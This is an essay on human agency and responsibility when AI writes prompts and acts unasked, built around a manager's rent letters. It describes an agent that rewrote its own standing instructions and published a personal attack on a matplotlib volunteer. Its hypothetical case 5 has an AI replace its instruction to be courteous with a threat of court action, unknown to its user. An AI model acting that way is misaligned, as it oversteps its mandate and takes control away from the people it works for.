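# Human agency and responsibility when AI writes the prompts and takes the first step

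## How the first step passes from people to AI

A prompt is the text used to instruct an AI model. It can be one question typed into a chat window, or several pages setting out a role, a goal, some rules and a few samples of good work. The model produces its output by continuing from that text, so rewording a prompt can turn a vague answer into a useful one. When chatbots reached the general public at the end of 2022, people wrote nearly all the prompts and a chatbot did nothing until someone sent it one, so it was clear who had asked for each answer.

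People no longer always write the prompt or take the first step. AI models now write prompts for themselves and for other models. AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions with tools, start work on a timer or when an email arrives, and some propose goals that their users never mentioned. (Engineers use the word "agent" without implying that the software is a moral agent.) This change complicates the ideas of human agency, a person's capacity to act for reasons and to direct what happens through those actions, and responsibility for the result. Philosophers and lawyers developed both ideas mainly for people who act directly or give orders to other people, and it is not obvious how well either applies when the order comes from a machine.

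### The stages of a task

Different parties can carry out different parts of a task, so "the AI did it" is too coarse a description to settle much. Suppose Maya manages a block of flats where several tenants are behind on their rent. Before any letter goes out, someone has to notice the arrears. Then a goal has to be chosen, because Maya might want the money by Friday, a payment plan, or just to find out whether a tenant is in trouble. The next stages are writing the instructions, planning which tenants to contact and in what order and tone, sending the letters, and checking that they were correct and had some effect. Finally, someone decides whether to stop or take stronger action. These stages overlap, and a bad result at the check can send everything back to the choice of goal.

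The first step is whatever starts the task, whether that is noticing the need, choosing the goal or writing the opening instruction. Delegation means handing a task to another with some freedom over how to do it. When people delegated to machines, they used to take the first step themselves. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025, updated July 2026), a working paper by two University of Michigan professors, explains why some freedom has to come with the task. A passenger in a driverless taxi cannot list every turn and every touch of the brake, so the passenger names a destination and the car works out the rest. In the paper's other example, someone asks an agent to buy a cinema ticket for a given evening. Without further prompting, the agent looks up showings and reviews, considers what the person has liked before and buys the ticket. The person still takes the first step by noticing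 a need and choosing a goal, and the agent then plans and acts.

Human assistants take first steps too. A good one would notice the unpaid rents before Maya did and have a letter ready. Because a person noticed the problem, chose a response and drafted the letter, Maya or a tenant could ask that person why. When software does the same work, it is less clear whom to ask.

### Prompts that AI writes

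In the mildest form of the handover, AI rewrites a person's prompt. When OpenAI added its image generator DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT in 2023, a user could type a few words and ChatGPT would expand them into a long description for the image model. The user still started the process, but ChatGPT wrote the text that the image model received.

Automatic prompt optimisation goes further, since it replaces the judgement of a human prompt writer with a search. Chengrun Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind described one such method in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023). It works as a loop:

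1. A person supplies a set of problems with known answers, and a rule for scoring.
2. A model tries a sample of the problems under a starting prompt, and a program records the share it gets right.
3. A second model receives a few of the problems, a list of the prompts tried so far with their scores, and a request for a new prompt that would score higher.
4. The second model writes several candidates.
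5. The first model tries the problems again under each candidate. The program adds the new scores to the list and drops the weakest prompts.
6. The loop goes back to step 3 and repeats until the scores stop rising.

On a standard set of school mathematics problems, prompts from this loop beat human-written ones by up to eight percentage points. One of the highest-scoring prompts told the model to take a deep breath and work on the problem step by step. The loop selected that prompt because it scored well, not because an engineer had reasoned that the phrase would help.

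A person still chooses the problems and the scoring rule, and these now define the goal instead of the wording. This is harmless for school mathematics, where people want only a right answer, but rent letters have no answer key. If the maker of Maya's software scored letters by the share of tenants who pay within two weeks, the search would favour whatever wording gets people to pay, and a frightening letter might score well. A person writing the instructions by hand would probably have included some courtesy without thinking about it, but the scoring rule includes only what somebody thought to measure.

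Agents also write prompts for one another. Chai and Railton describe systems in which several specialised agents divide a problem by handing each other tasks and exchanging feedback. Typically one agent breaks up the job and writes a prompt for each of the others. In Maya's office, one might read the accounts, another draft the letter and a third check the tone, and she would see none of the text they exchanged. Chai and Railton consider it an open problem to keep such agents aligned with each other and with human goals, and they point out that interactions among agents can produce effects that do not appear when each agent is tested alone.

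### Agents that start unasked

All of this can still begin with a human request, but scheduled and event-driven agents start without one. OpenAI's Pulse, introduced in September 2025, does research overnight from a user's chats, memory and connected calendar, and in the morning shows the user cards they never asked for. The blog post *Unprompted* quotes OpenAI's ambition for progress to happen "even when you are not asking" and gives the industry's name for such products, "ambient agents". Google's comparable product, Gemini Agent, can reach a user's email, calendar, files and smart-home devices, and runs scheduled tasks on its own through a service called Gemini Spark, according to *Gemini Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by the security company Adversa AI.

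A timer alone is not much of a first step. If Maya writes a reminder and schedules it for the first of every month, the timer starts each run, but she has made every choice that matters. The software does more when an agent starts up, reads the accounts, picks out three tenants and proposes a letter, because it then supplies the reason for writing as well as the timing.

Even so, the AI has usually not supplied the goal. *Position* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026), a conference paper on proactive AI, sorts existing designs by how they handle initiative. Anticipatory systems predict what a user will need next and offer it early. Autonomous systems commit to a goal and pursue it over many steps with little further prompting. Mixed-initiative systems focus on deciding who should act, when and how forcefully, so they may ask a question or hold back. The paper finds that all three assume somebody has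 already fixed the task's goal, relevant facts and measure of success. On this account, an agent can "notice" Maya's arrears because somebody earlier decided that it should look for unpaid rent. If nothing in its task connects repairs with rent, it would be much less likely to notice that a tenant has stopped paying because the heating has been broken since October.

Kaur and colleagues also warn that early action can destroy the evidence that the task was wrongly framed. For example, a tenant who pays under threat drops off the list of arrears, so the agent records a success while the heating stays broken. They still want agents to take initiative by raising questions the user has overlooked, within limits on when and how strongly to intervene. People would then leave more of the noticing, and some of the choice of goals, to AI. Their claim about present systems seems right as a description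 of the usual design, but it rests on a survey of published research, so a commercial product could already have gone beyond it.

The last kind of handover concerns standing instructions, the text an agent reads each time it runs, which sets its role, aims and limits. These instructions are often in an ordinary file, which the agent may be able to edit. There are sensible reasons to allow this, such as saving users from having to repeat a correction. At the next run, the agent reads any line it has added along with the rest. Unless somebody keeps a history of the file, nothing in it shows which words a person wrote and which the agent added. Several small edits, each with a plausible reason, can then move the instructions some distance from what the person wrote. This has happened outside the laboratory. In early 2026, an agent that could edit its own standing instructions published a personal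 attack on a volunteer who had turned down its code for matplotlib, a charting library.

### How far the change had gone by late 2026

Software development shows the change most clearly, because companies there measure how much of the work AI does. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports, from the company's own figures, that AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% at the time of the article, with human developers reviewing the result. Even so, Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which assesses how far AI is speeding up the laboratory's own work, concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research and development end to end,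 and that humans remained involved even where AI was automating parts of it.

The two percentages do not conflict, because they cover different groups of staff and measure different things. One measures who typed the code, and the other measures whether anyone helped steer it. AI has largely taken over the acting stage, while people still do much of the choosing and checking. The remaining 12% or so does not show that AI chose those tasks, since a person may have asked for a change that then went through without steering.

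OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how coding agents are speeding up the company's AI research and where their performance remains uneven. It similarly counts output, including lines of code changed and research experiments. The number of experiments can show that more work is getting done, but it cannot by itself show whether a researcher or an agent thought of them.

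Some executives describe a larger role for AI. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities in an interview at the end of November. That seems hard to reconcile with the October finding of no significant acceleration. The difference may be partly one of definition, because the article explains the term as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors, and scientists could still choose the direction of that work. On the evidence so far, much of the planning and acting has passed to AI, the writing of instructions is starting to pass, and the choice of goals has passed least.

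### What it takes to be an agent

Whether that pattern leaves people as the ones who act depends on what acting requires. Chai and Railton decline to give a single definition of agency. They list capacities that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree, which gives each system a profile instead of a rank:

1. Representation: detecting and modelling the surroundings, its own state and the behaviours open to it.
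2. Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals or values, and spending resources on them.
3. Expectation: combining the first two capacities to assign an expected value to each available behaviour.
4. Decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of those values or some other criterion.
5. Planning and self-monitoring: working out and carrying through a sequence of actions over time.
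6. Learning: detecting a mismatch between what it expected and what happened, and revising its expectations.
7. Autonomy: exercising the other six more or less without outside control.

Chai and Railton deliberately set a low bar for agency. They see little reason to deny some claim to agency to a sponge larva, which has no proper nervous system and cannot plan, but swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. They grant the same to a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up. A grain of sand that the current carries along the larva's path does not qualify, because no goal or internal resource explains where it goes.

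An agent that handles rent letters would score fairly well on most of the list, because it has a model of the accounts, compares options, plans and may learn from replies. On goal-directedness, Chai and Railton observe that, for now, the goals of AI systems are "mostly specified exogenously by the humans operating them", which leaves the systems free to choose their sub-goals and plans. They treat this as a fact about current engineering. The idea of agency doesn't require it, and animals and people revise their final goals as well as their plans.

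The line between a goal and a sub-goal is not always clear. Suppose Maya tells an agent to collect overdue rent courteously, and the agent later stops being courteous because polite letters aren't working. If Maya wanted courtesy only as a way to get paid, the agent has revised a plan, which delegation normally allows. If she valued courtesy for its own sake, the agent has changed one of her goals. Her instruction may not show which she meant, and she may not have thought about it herself.

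Calling such software an agent does not imply that the person has stopped acting. One party can gain agency without another losing it; a captain and a helmsman both act when the ship turns. Calling the software an agent also does not imply that it can bear responsibility, any more than a sponge larva can. Chai and Railton's paper treats self-reflection and regulating oneself by norms as further capacities, beyond the seven, that belong to more sophisticated agents.

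### Four meanings of "responsible"

The word "responsible" also has several meanings. An action is attributable to a person when it counts as their own because it expresses what they judged or cared about. A person is answerable for something when others can properly ask them to give reasons for it. A person is accountable when they are open to blame, sanction or a duty to repair. Legal liability is what a court can order somebody to pay or do under the rules of its jurisdiction, which sometimes impose liability on people who did nothing wrong. The philosopher Gary Watson separated attributability from accountability in 1996, and David Shoemaker argued in 2011 that answerability is distinct from both.

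The four often apply together, so one word is usually enough. When something goes wrong in an unusual way, some may apply without the others. Suppose a tenant pays on time but the bank records the payment late, and Maya writes the tenant a stern letter because of it. The sternness is attributable to her because she chose it. She is answerable because the tenant can fairly ask her to explain. But if she checked the accounts with reasonable care, blame seems out of place, and she may owe the tenant little more than a correction. Her employer could be liable for any loss even if it did not know about the letter.

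AI makes it even easier to separate explaining an action from being responsible for it. A model can write a fluent and possibly accurate explanation of why it sent a letter, but a tenant who wants an apology or compensation needs someone who can owe it.

### Maya's five letters

The cases below keep the flats, the arrears and the tenants the same, and change only how the letter comes about.

In case 1, Maya writes the prompt. The tenant in flat 6 is two months behind on rent, so she asks an AI model for a polite letter that offers to discuss instalments. She reads the draft and sends it.

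In case 2 she states only her goal, to collect the overdue rent by the end of the month. The AI turns this into a detailed prompt, which she does not see, and uses it to draft the letter she sends.

In case 3 she has asked for nothing. The AI detects the arrears overnight and shows her a proposed letter in the morning, and she clicks yes.

In case 4, Maya has given the AI standing permission to send a courteous reminder to any tenant more than fourteen days late. The AI sends the letters itself. She can look at a log of them and can stop the AI at any time.

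Case 5 starts the same way, but the AI then rewrites its own standing instructions. After several polite reminders brought no money, the AI replaced the instruction to be courteous with one to be firm, and its next letter threatens court action. Maya did not write the new instruction and has not read it.

| Stage | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the arrears | Maya | Maya | AI | AI | AI |
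| Choosing the goal | Maya | Maya | AI proposes, Maya accepts | Maya, in advance | Maya, in advance; AI alters the terms |
| Writing the instructions | Maya | AI | AI | Maya, in advance | Maya, then AI |
| Planning and drafting | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Sending | Maya | Maya | AI, after Maya's click | AI | AI |
| Checking | Maya | Maya | Maya, if she reads it | Maya, if she opens the log | Maya, if she opens the log |
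| Stopping | Maya | Maya | Maya can refuse | Maya can halt it | Maya can halt it, if she learns of the change |

Maya's part does not shrink evenly from left to right. In case 4 she does nothing on the day a letter goes out, which looks like less than a click, but she chose the policy and put it into words. In case 3 the AI supplied both the goal and the words, and she only consented. How the two cases rank therefore depends on whether one thinks agency lies in starting things or in having a say over each result. Her own sense of control might follow yet another order, since people can feel more or less in control than they are.

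In every case, the tenant gets a letter with the same letterhead and Maya's name at the bottom. Is Maya acting when the letter goes out, and who is responsible for it?

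## Whether an action must originate in the person who performs it

There is a simple argument that Maya stops acting once the AI goes first:

1. An action is mine only if it starts with me.
2. When AI writes the prompt, the action starts with the AI.
3. So when AI writes the prompt, the resulting action is not mine.

In case 3, for example, the AI notices the arrears overnight and proposes a letter, and Maya clicks yes. If the argument is sound, her role is much like the postman's. The letter could not arrive without her, but the act of writing to the tenant belongs to somebody or something else.

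The conclusion follows only if "starts with" means the same thing in both premises, and it is hard to find one meaning that makes both true.

### What philosophers have meant by an origin

Premise 1 goes back at least to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, which describes a voluntary act as one whose "moving principle" is in the agent, who also knows the particular circumstances. An act is compulsory only when the cause is external and the person contributes nothing, as when a wind carries someone away. A captain who throws cargo overboard does so because of a storm, and nobody would choose to do it in calm weather. Aristotle still counts the act as closer to voluntary, because what moved the captain's limbs was in him and he could have refrained. He also rejects the excuse that pleasant things force us from outside, since people do everything for the sake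 of such things and every act would then be compulsory. By that reasoning, a well-written letter with a button under it does not compel Maya.

Aristotle's other condition, knowledge, is harder for Maya to meet. He lists what a person can be ignorant of, including what they are doing, whom it affects, what it is for, and whether they are doing it gently or violently. Someone who gives a man a drink to save him but kills him with it has acted from ignorance, and the act was involuntary if the giver regrets it. Maya would be in a similar position if she sent a letter without knowing which tenant would receive it, or without knowing that it had changed from a reminder into a threat.

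In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Immanuel Kant set out two opposed arguments about whether a cause can start a series of events by itself. The first is that some causes must do so, because if every event needed an earlier cause, the chain of causes would never have a first member. The second is that such a cause would have no connection with its own previous state, which would break the lawful order that experience depends on, so free causes are a fiction. Notes from UC Davis give Kant's example of a person who freely decides to rise from a chair. The person's earlier states do not cause the decision, which begins a new series of events. Kant thought both sides could be right, because natural law governs the world as it appears to us, while freedom might belong to things as they are in themselves.

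None of this distinguishes people who act on a prompt from people who act without one. Someone who gets up because a visitor has knocked can begin a new series of events in Kant's sense, if the knock did not determine the decision.

In *The Human Condition* (1958), the political theorist Hannah Arendt defined acting in its most general sense as taking an initiative and setting something in motion. People begin things among other people, whose presence may stimulate an action but, in her view, never conditions it. Her definition appears to support premise 1 strongly, but it covers little of what people do. *Arendt's Notion of Natality* (Totschnig, 2017) explains that she separated action from "behavior", which follows custom, so action is rare. Totschnig's own examples of action include speaking up against the prevailing view at a meeting.

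By that measure, Maya was not acting when she wrote routine rent reminders by hand, so handing them to AI cannot have stopped her from acting. But it could cost her a chance to do something less routine. A manager who goes through the arrears herself might ring the tenant in flat 6, hear that the heating is broken and suspend the rent until it works.

Arendt also gives a reason to doubt that whoever begins an action owns all of it. Greek had two verbs for acting, *archein* for beginning or leading and *prattein* for carrying through, and Latin had a similar pair. She took this to reflect an older understanding in which one person begins an action and many join in to finish it, each side depending on the other. Later, beginning came to mean giving orders, and carrying through came to mean obeying them. Ordinary prompting follows this later pattern, with Maya giving the orders. In case 3, the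 AI begins and Maya helps to finish. On the older understanding, someone who joins an action and carries it through is acting too. But Arendt was writing about people who join other people, and she might well not have accepted software as the beginner.

The philosopher Robert Kane has a more demanding version of premise 1. He is a libertarian about free will (not in the political sense), so he believes that people have free will and could not have it if earlier events determined everything. In *Libertarianism*, Kane (2009) requires "ultimate responsibility", which means that a person must be partly responsible for anything that is sufficient to explain why they acted. If Maya's character and motives fully explain why she sends a firm letter, she must be partly responsible, through earlier voluntary choices, for having that character. Those choices must meet the same requirement, and the regress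 would never end unless some of them had no sufficient cause. Kane calls these self-forming actions. In his example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault and is torn between getting help and going on. She has her own reasons for either choice, and her choice helps form the character from which she will later act.

Critics object that a choice without a sufficient cause is a matter of luck. Kane replies that chance doesn't always excuse. An assassin whose arm might have wavered at random has still killed his victim if the shot hits. Kane admits that the assassin, unlike the businesswoman, has only one aim, but he argues that both of her competing efforts are her own. Whether or not that argument works, Kane thinks most of what people do comes from a will they have already formed, so his theory does not require every act to originate afresh in the person. On this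 view, a firm letter could be fully Maya's even if she could hardly have done otherwise that morning and somebody else spotted the arrears.

### Whether a machine can originate anything

The old reason for denying premise 2 comes from Ada Lovelace, who wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. In Note G of 1843, reprinted in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" but could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. If that is true of every computer, an AI-written prompt originates with whoever programmed or instructed the AI.

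Lovelace's remark is out of date as a description of current AI models. A prompt-optimisation loop at Google DeepMind produced a prompt telling a model to take a deep breath. No engineer had ordered it to do so or knew that the phrase would help. The software originated that suggestion in the everyday sense in which a colleague originates one.

A weaker version of her point still holds. People chose the loop's scoring rule, and training gave the model dispositions it did not choose. Nobody has shown that such a system meets Kane's condition, which requires an agent to be responsible for the sources of its own motives.

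The argument against Maya's agency fails because "starts with" is ambiguous. If it means being the ultimate source, premise 1 has serious defenders, at least as a claim about a person's character, but premise 2 is probably false. If it means supplying the idea or setting off the chain of events, premise 2 is often true, but premise 1 then has to be true of ordinary prompted action. Even if premise 2 is false in the first sense, it doesn't follow that the action originates with Maya, because it could originate with the developer.

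### Actions that someone else prompts

On an everyday reading, premise 1 would imply that most of what people do at work is not their own action. Maya sends a plumber because a tenant reports a leak, and a doctor examines a knee because a patient complains about it. Nobody concludes that the tenant sent the plumber or that the patient did the examining. The requests gave Maya and the doctor reasons to act, and they acted on them.

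People sometimes react badly when the prompt comes from AI. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, benjosaur imagines forgetting friends' birthdays and getting help from a machine. A calendar reminder seems acceptable. But when he tells Ann that an AI agent told him it was her birthday and that he should wish her well, she calls him a psychopath. Yet he set up both reminders and sends the message himself in both versions. The post suggests that Ann might have forgiven him if he had said the agent "reminded" him instead of "told" him.

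Ann's complaint may be about whether the sender had her in mind, and have little to do with who acted. A birthday message is supposed to show such thought, and a late-night instruction to an AI is weak evidence of it. Remembering is part of the gift, so delegating it changes what Ann receives. Rent reminders are different because a tenant has no particular interest in whether Maya thought of the debt unaided.

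So a prompt from outside does not by itself cancel a person's agency. Koralus (2025) raises a more serious worry in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*. He argues that as automated recommendations and ways of framing choices spread, the priorities that determine where people end up originate less and less in the people themselves. Someone could then become more effective while governing their own life less. For example, Maya might collect more rent than ever while the software determines what counts as a good month.

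### Starting a movement and stopping it

All these examples assume that the person starts the final movement, whoever suggested it. A well-known 1983 experiment by the physiologist Benjamin Libet and three colleagues seemed to show otherwise. They asked people to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it, without planning when. The participants watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds, and afterwards reported where it had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the arm recorded when the muscle became active, while others on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary movement and that researchers can see clearly only by averaging many trials.

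For movements that people had not planned, the build-up began on average about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active. The reported wish to move came only about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. Libet concluded that the brain starts such an act about a third of a second before the person is aware of wanting it.

Libet proposed that a person can still veto a movement in the last 100 to 200 milliseconds before it, so he did not conclude that people merely watch their actions happen. In a related test, participants prepared to move at an agreed clock time and then held back. The build-up of brain activity appeared but faded before the agreed time. This is weak support for a veto because the participants knew from the start that they were going to cancel.

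In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene offered a different explanation of the build-up. Their model follows a level of brain activity, x, over short steps of time:

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + noise

Here, I is a weak, steady push that comes from having agreed to move at some point, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, and the noise is random fluctuation. The person moves when x crosses a threshold. The push alone would bring x to I/k, just short of the threshold, so a random upswing has to carry it across. If researchers average only the activity before crossings, they get a slow rise because they have selected the upswings. The start of the rise therefore need not mark a decision. In this model, the commitment to move comes at the crossing, much closer to the time of the reported wish.

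The three researchers tested this by adding unpredictable clicks and asking people to move as soon as they heard one. The fastest responses followed a slow build-up of brain activity that had begun before the click. People could not have been preparing for a click they could not foresee, so the result supports the idea that this activity drifts up and down by itself and that people respond faster when it happens to be high. The model removes Libet's main reason for thinking that the brain decides before conscious intention arises, although it does not prove that conscious intention starts the movement. It also implies that chance partly determines when the movement begins.

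Later evidence on stopping is better than Libet's. Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) used a computer to detect the build-up as it happened and switch on a stop light. People could cancel a movement until roughly 200 milliseconds before it began, but after that they could not hold it back completely. The build-up therefore starts before a person is committed to moving. Because the computer gave the cue to stop, the experiment doesn't show that people can veto a movement without one.

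These timings don't apply to Maya's letters, because the participants had no reason to prefer one moment to another, while Maya can spend ten minutes weighing what a letter will do to a family. The setup of the experiment is more relevant. The researchers took the first step by asking people to move, and the participants agreed without fixing a time, but everyone would still say that the participants flexed their own wrists.

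A veto would not fully preserve Maya's agency either. She could use it to refuse a bad letter, but not to offer a rent holiday that the AI never proposed.

### Endorsement in place of origin

If starting an act does not make it a person's own, something else must. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people differ from other animals in having desires about their desires. He describes two drug addicts who both want the drug and take it. One hates the craving and wants a different desire to determine what he does, while the other is glad of the craving and would try to renew it if it faded. Frankfurt holds that the unwilling addict is moved against his own will, and that the willing addict has made the desire his own. In later work he added that it does not matter how the person came to have the desire or to identify with it.

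Endorsement in this sense means accepting a goal or desire as one's own on reflection, wherever it came from. If the AI proposes a payment plan and Maya finds, on reflection, that this is how she wants to treat her tenants, the plan is hers even though the AI suggested it first. But she can also accept a suggestion without endorsing it. Suppose she clicks yes because she wants an empty list before lunch, and would be ashamed to be the kind of manager who writes to people for that reason. She is then in something like the unwilling addict's position, though her desire is much easier to resist. Whether people who click yes have endorsed anything is partly an empirical question, which requires evidence about how they approve suggestions on a screen.

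Gary Watson asked in 1975 why a desire about other desires should count as more truly the person's own, when it is only one more desire. Someone might hold it carelessly, or have picked it up from an advertisement. Frankfurt later proposed that such a desire is the person's own if they are satisfied with it and have no wish to change it. That stops the regress to ever higher desires, but a thoroughly manipulated person could be satisfied too.

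### When the AI shaped the wish

Derk Pereboom, a contributor to *Four Views on Free Will* by Fischer, Kane and colleagues, bases an argument on that possibility. In each of four cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White for personal gain. Plum endorses the desire he acts on, can respond to reasons, and is not driven by an irresistible urge.

1. Neuroscientists intervene directly in Plum's brain as he deliberates, which causes him to reason selfishly.
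2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life so that he would often reason selfishly, as he now does.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing, but earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything that happens, including his reasoning.

Pereboom expects most people to agree that Plum does not deserve blame in case 1. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to make Plum blameworthy, so Plum is not blameworthy in case 4 either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation of why Plum is not blameworthy is that causes beyond Plum's control determined what he did.

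Philosophers who think that responsibility is compatible with determinism have two main replies. Some look for a relevant difference between the cases, such as that a team of neuroscientists is using Plum for its own purposes while the laws of nature have none. Others, notably Michael McKenna, reason from case 4 back to case 1. If it is an open question whether Plum is responsible in case 4, and the cases are alike in what matters, then it is also an open question in case 1. Kane would accept neither reply. For him the central question of free will is whether a person's will traces back entirely to things outside their control, and his list of such things includes "hidden controllers".

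The argument cannot show that AI in particular takes agency away, since its conclusion also covers people who have never used a computer. But its first steps weaken Frankfurt's claim that history is irrelevant, and they apply to software that is easy to imagine. Suppose that each morning for a year the rent software shows Maya a ranking of her tenants by "risk", with late payers in red and no mention of repairs. She used to care most about keeping good tenants for a long time, but gradually she comes to care most about clearing the red names. When the AI then proposes a firm letter, she approves it with full conviction, acting on a wish that the software helped to produce.

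In John Christman's theory of autonomy, such cases depend on how the person came to have the desire. In a 1991 paper, he proposed that a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist the process that formed it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to it. The person must also be able to reflect on that process without self-deception or influences that block reflection. If the ranking simply listed debts by age, Maya might look back and say that it made her notice something she had neglected. If the developer earned a fee per letter and had tuned the display to make managers send more of them, she would probably be angry, and her wish would fail the test.

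Christman's condition seems a better test for AI than either of the simpler ones. Requiring every wish to start with Maya would rule out what she learned from her parents and colleagues. If endorsement alone were enough, any influence would pass if it was thorough enough to win her endorsement. In practice, though, Maya may be unable to apply Christman's condition. She would need to know what the developer had tuned the display to do, and a year of seeing names in red may have changed the standards she would use to judge it. Christman excludes influences that block reflection, but a person under such an influence may find it hard to detect.

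How far AI shapes what people want is an empirical question. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had about 1,500 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side, and both their posts and their answers to a later survey leaned towards that side. But Koralus, who fears this kind of influence, points out that researchers have found it hard to establish systematic effects of framing on choice, and that some scholars see no evidence that nudges work once they correct for journals' preference for positive results. Such influence is much weaker than that of Professor Plum's neuroscientists. A biased display probably makes some wishes more likely without determining any of them, so Maya's wish may be partly hers.

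### Permissions given in advance

Standing permissions cast doubt on premise 2 even in its everyday sense. In case 4, the AI picks the tenant and sends the reminder while Maya is asleep, but she had already decided that every tenant more than fourteen days late should get one. benjosaur makes the same point about a calendar that the user has programmed to say "You should message her." The instruction feels like an intrusion, although the agency behind it belongs to "past you".

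Aristotle says that you cannot call back a stone once you have thrown it, but it was in your power to throw it. He also says that what we can achieve through the efforts of friends is, in a sense, achievable by us, because the moving principle is in ourselves. Both points suggest that the letter originates in Maya's earlier choice.

Neither comparison fits exactly. A stone does not choose whom to hit. A friend uses judgement, but is then acting too, and Aristotle's remark is about what lies within our power, not about whose act it is when a friend helps. The stone is the closer match in case 4 because Maya's permission is narrow: she fixed the threshold, the tone and the purpose. Unlike the thrower, though, she can stop the next letter. If she had told the AI to "deal with the tenants", the friend would be the closer match.

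That night, she does not know the particulars. If a tenant appears late only because the bank recorded a payment wrongly, she has unknowingly reminded someone who owes nothing. Aristotle would not excuse every such mistake. He notes that lawmakers doubled the penalties for drunken offenders, who caused their own ignorance because they could have chosen not to get drunk, and that they also punish ignorance that comes from carelessness. A manager who never opens the log could easily have avoided her ignorance.

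If Maya's early choice can make the AI's later act partly hers, then the AI's early choices can also make her later act less fully her own. benjosaur, who works on AI in government, describes the use of AI to sort public responses to a proposed policy into themes. Officials still make the final decision, but the themes limit which decisions look reasonable to them. In case 3, Maya likewise makes the final decision about one proposed letter, but the AI has already decided that the matter calls for a letter.

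The accounts therefore disagree about which of her five letters are her own acts:

| Account | What makes the letter Maya's act | Cases that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1, in the everyday sense | She set things going | 1 and 2; also 4, if giving the permission counts |
| Aristotle | It came from her, and she knew the particulars | 1; 2 and 3 if she read the letter; 4 as a policy, less clearly for each letter |
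| Arendt | She began something new among other people | None, while the letters are routine |
| Kane | It flows from a will that she helped to form and that nobody else controls | 1 to 3; in 4, the permission |
| Frankfurt | She stands behind the desire it serves | 1 to 4, if she does |
| Christman | She would not reject how she came to have the desire | 1 to 4, unless the AI formed the desire in a way she would reject |

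On every account, the threat in Case 5 is not Maya's. She asked for courtesy and does not know that the AI replaced that word in its instructions. Even if she knowingly let it edit them, she did not thereby adopt each edit. If she reads the new line next week and decides that she likes it, the firm policy will be hers from then on, but the earlier letter will still have gone out without her writing it or knowing about it.

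Case 1, in which she types the prompt herself, is a weaker example of an action originating in her than it appears. If she wants to press the tenant in flat 6 because she has spent a year seeing tenants' names in red, and she would be appalled to learn why the developer chose that display, then her letter fails Christman's test even though she took every visible first step. A letter that the AI proposed could pass if it served something she has cared about for years.

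## Whether a person intends what an AI does on a vague instruction

Maya can want the rent for entirely her own reasons and still not know what the letter asking for it says. In case 2, she tells the AI only to collect the overdue rent by the end of the month, and it decides how. Suppose it drafts a letter to the tenant in flat 6 that also says arrears could affect the reference Maya gives his next landlord. She skims the draft, misses that sentence and sends the letter. The tenant borrows money from his sister and pays the next day.

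Maya clearly meant to collect the rent. It is less clear whether she meant to pressure the tenant through his reference, since she neither asked for that nor ruled it out.

### Being able to say why

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe proposed that an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask the person "Why are you doing that?" as a request for a reason. The question does not apply if the person can honestly reply "I didn't know I was doing that", or knows they are doing it only from watching themselves. "No particular reason" still counts as an answer, because the person who gives it accepts that the question applies.

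One act fits many descriptions, and the test can give a different result for each. Anscombe imagines a man working a pump handle to fill a house's tank with poisoned water. He is moving his arm, pumping, topping up the water supply and poisoning the people who live there. If someone asks why he is moving his arm, he can say that he is pumping, and each further "why" leads to the next description, ending with the poisoning. He does all four things intentionally. His arm also casts a moving shadow, but he hasn't noticed it, so he isn't casting it intentionally.

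By this test, Maya intentionally asked the tenant for rent but did not intentionally threaten his reference. If she had read the sentence and left it in, she would have had to answer for it, even if her only answer was that it seemed likely to work. Frey (2023) notes that, for Anscombe, other people can usually tell under which descriptions an act is intentional, because they can watch the person act and ask when unsure. The tenant has only the letter, and every sentence in it looks equally deliberate.

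Anscombe also thought that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it, and she called this practical knowledge. In *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, Thompson (1998) explains Anscombe's comparison between a shopper's list and the list a detective makes while following the shopper. If the list and the basket don't match, the detective corrects the list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. Maya's instruction is like a shopping list with one item on it, the rent. She has to read the letter as the detective would to find out what else she is telling the tenant.

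In another of Anscombe's examples, a man directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders, without seeing it or getting reports from the site. He knows what the building is like because he has settled every detail. Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, takes this to mean that the agent is whoever settles what to do next, so the director is the builder even though the workmen carry the doors and pillars. Maya, by contrast, settled almost nothing about the letter. But a strict version of this requirement would rule out nearly every manager as the agent of their staff's work, and Anscombe herself calls the director's imagination superhuman.

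Hubbs (2016), in *Anscombe on Intentions and Commands*, explains why giving orders is not enough by itself. Orders and intentions both specify something to bring about, and both can fail in execution. But Anscombe held that a person's description of their own intentional action is knowledge and that an order is not. Maya can know exactly what she asked the AI to do without knowing what it is doing.

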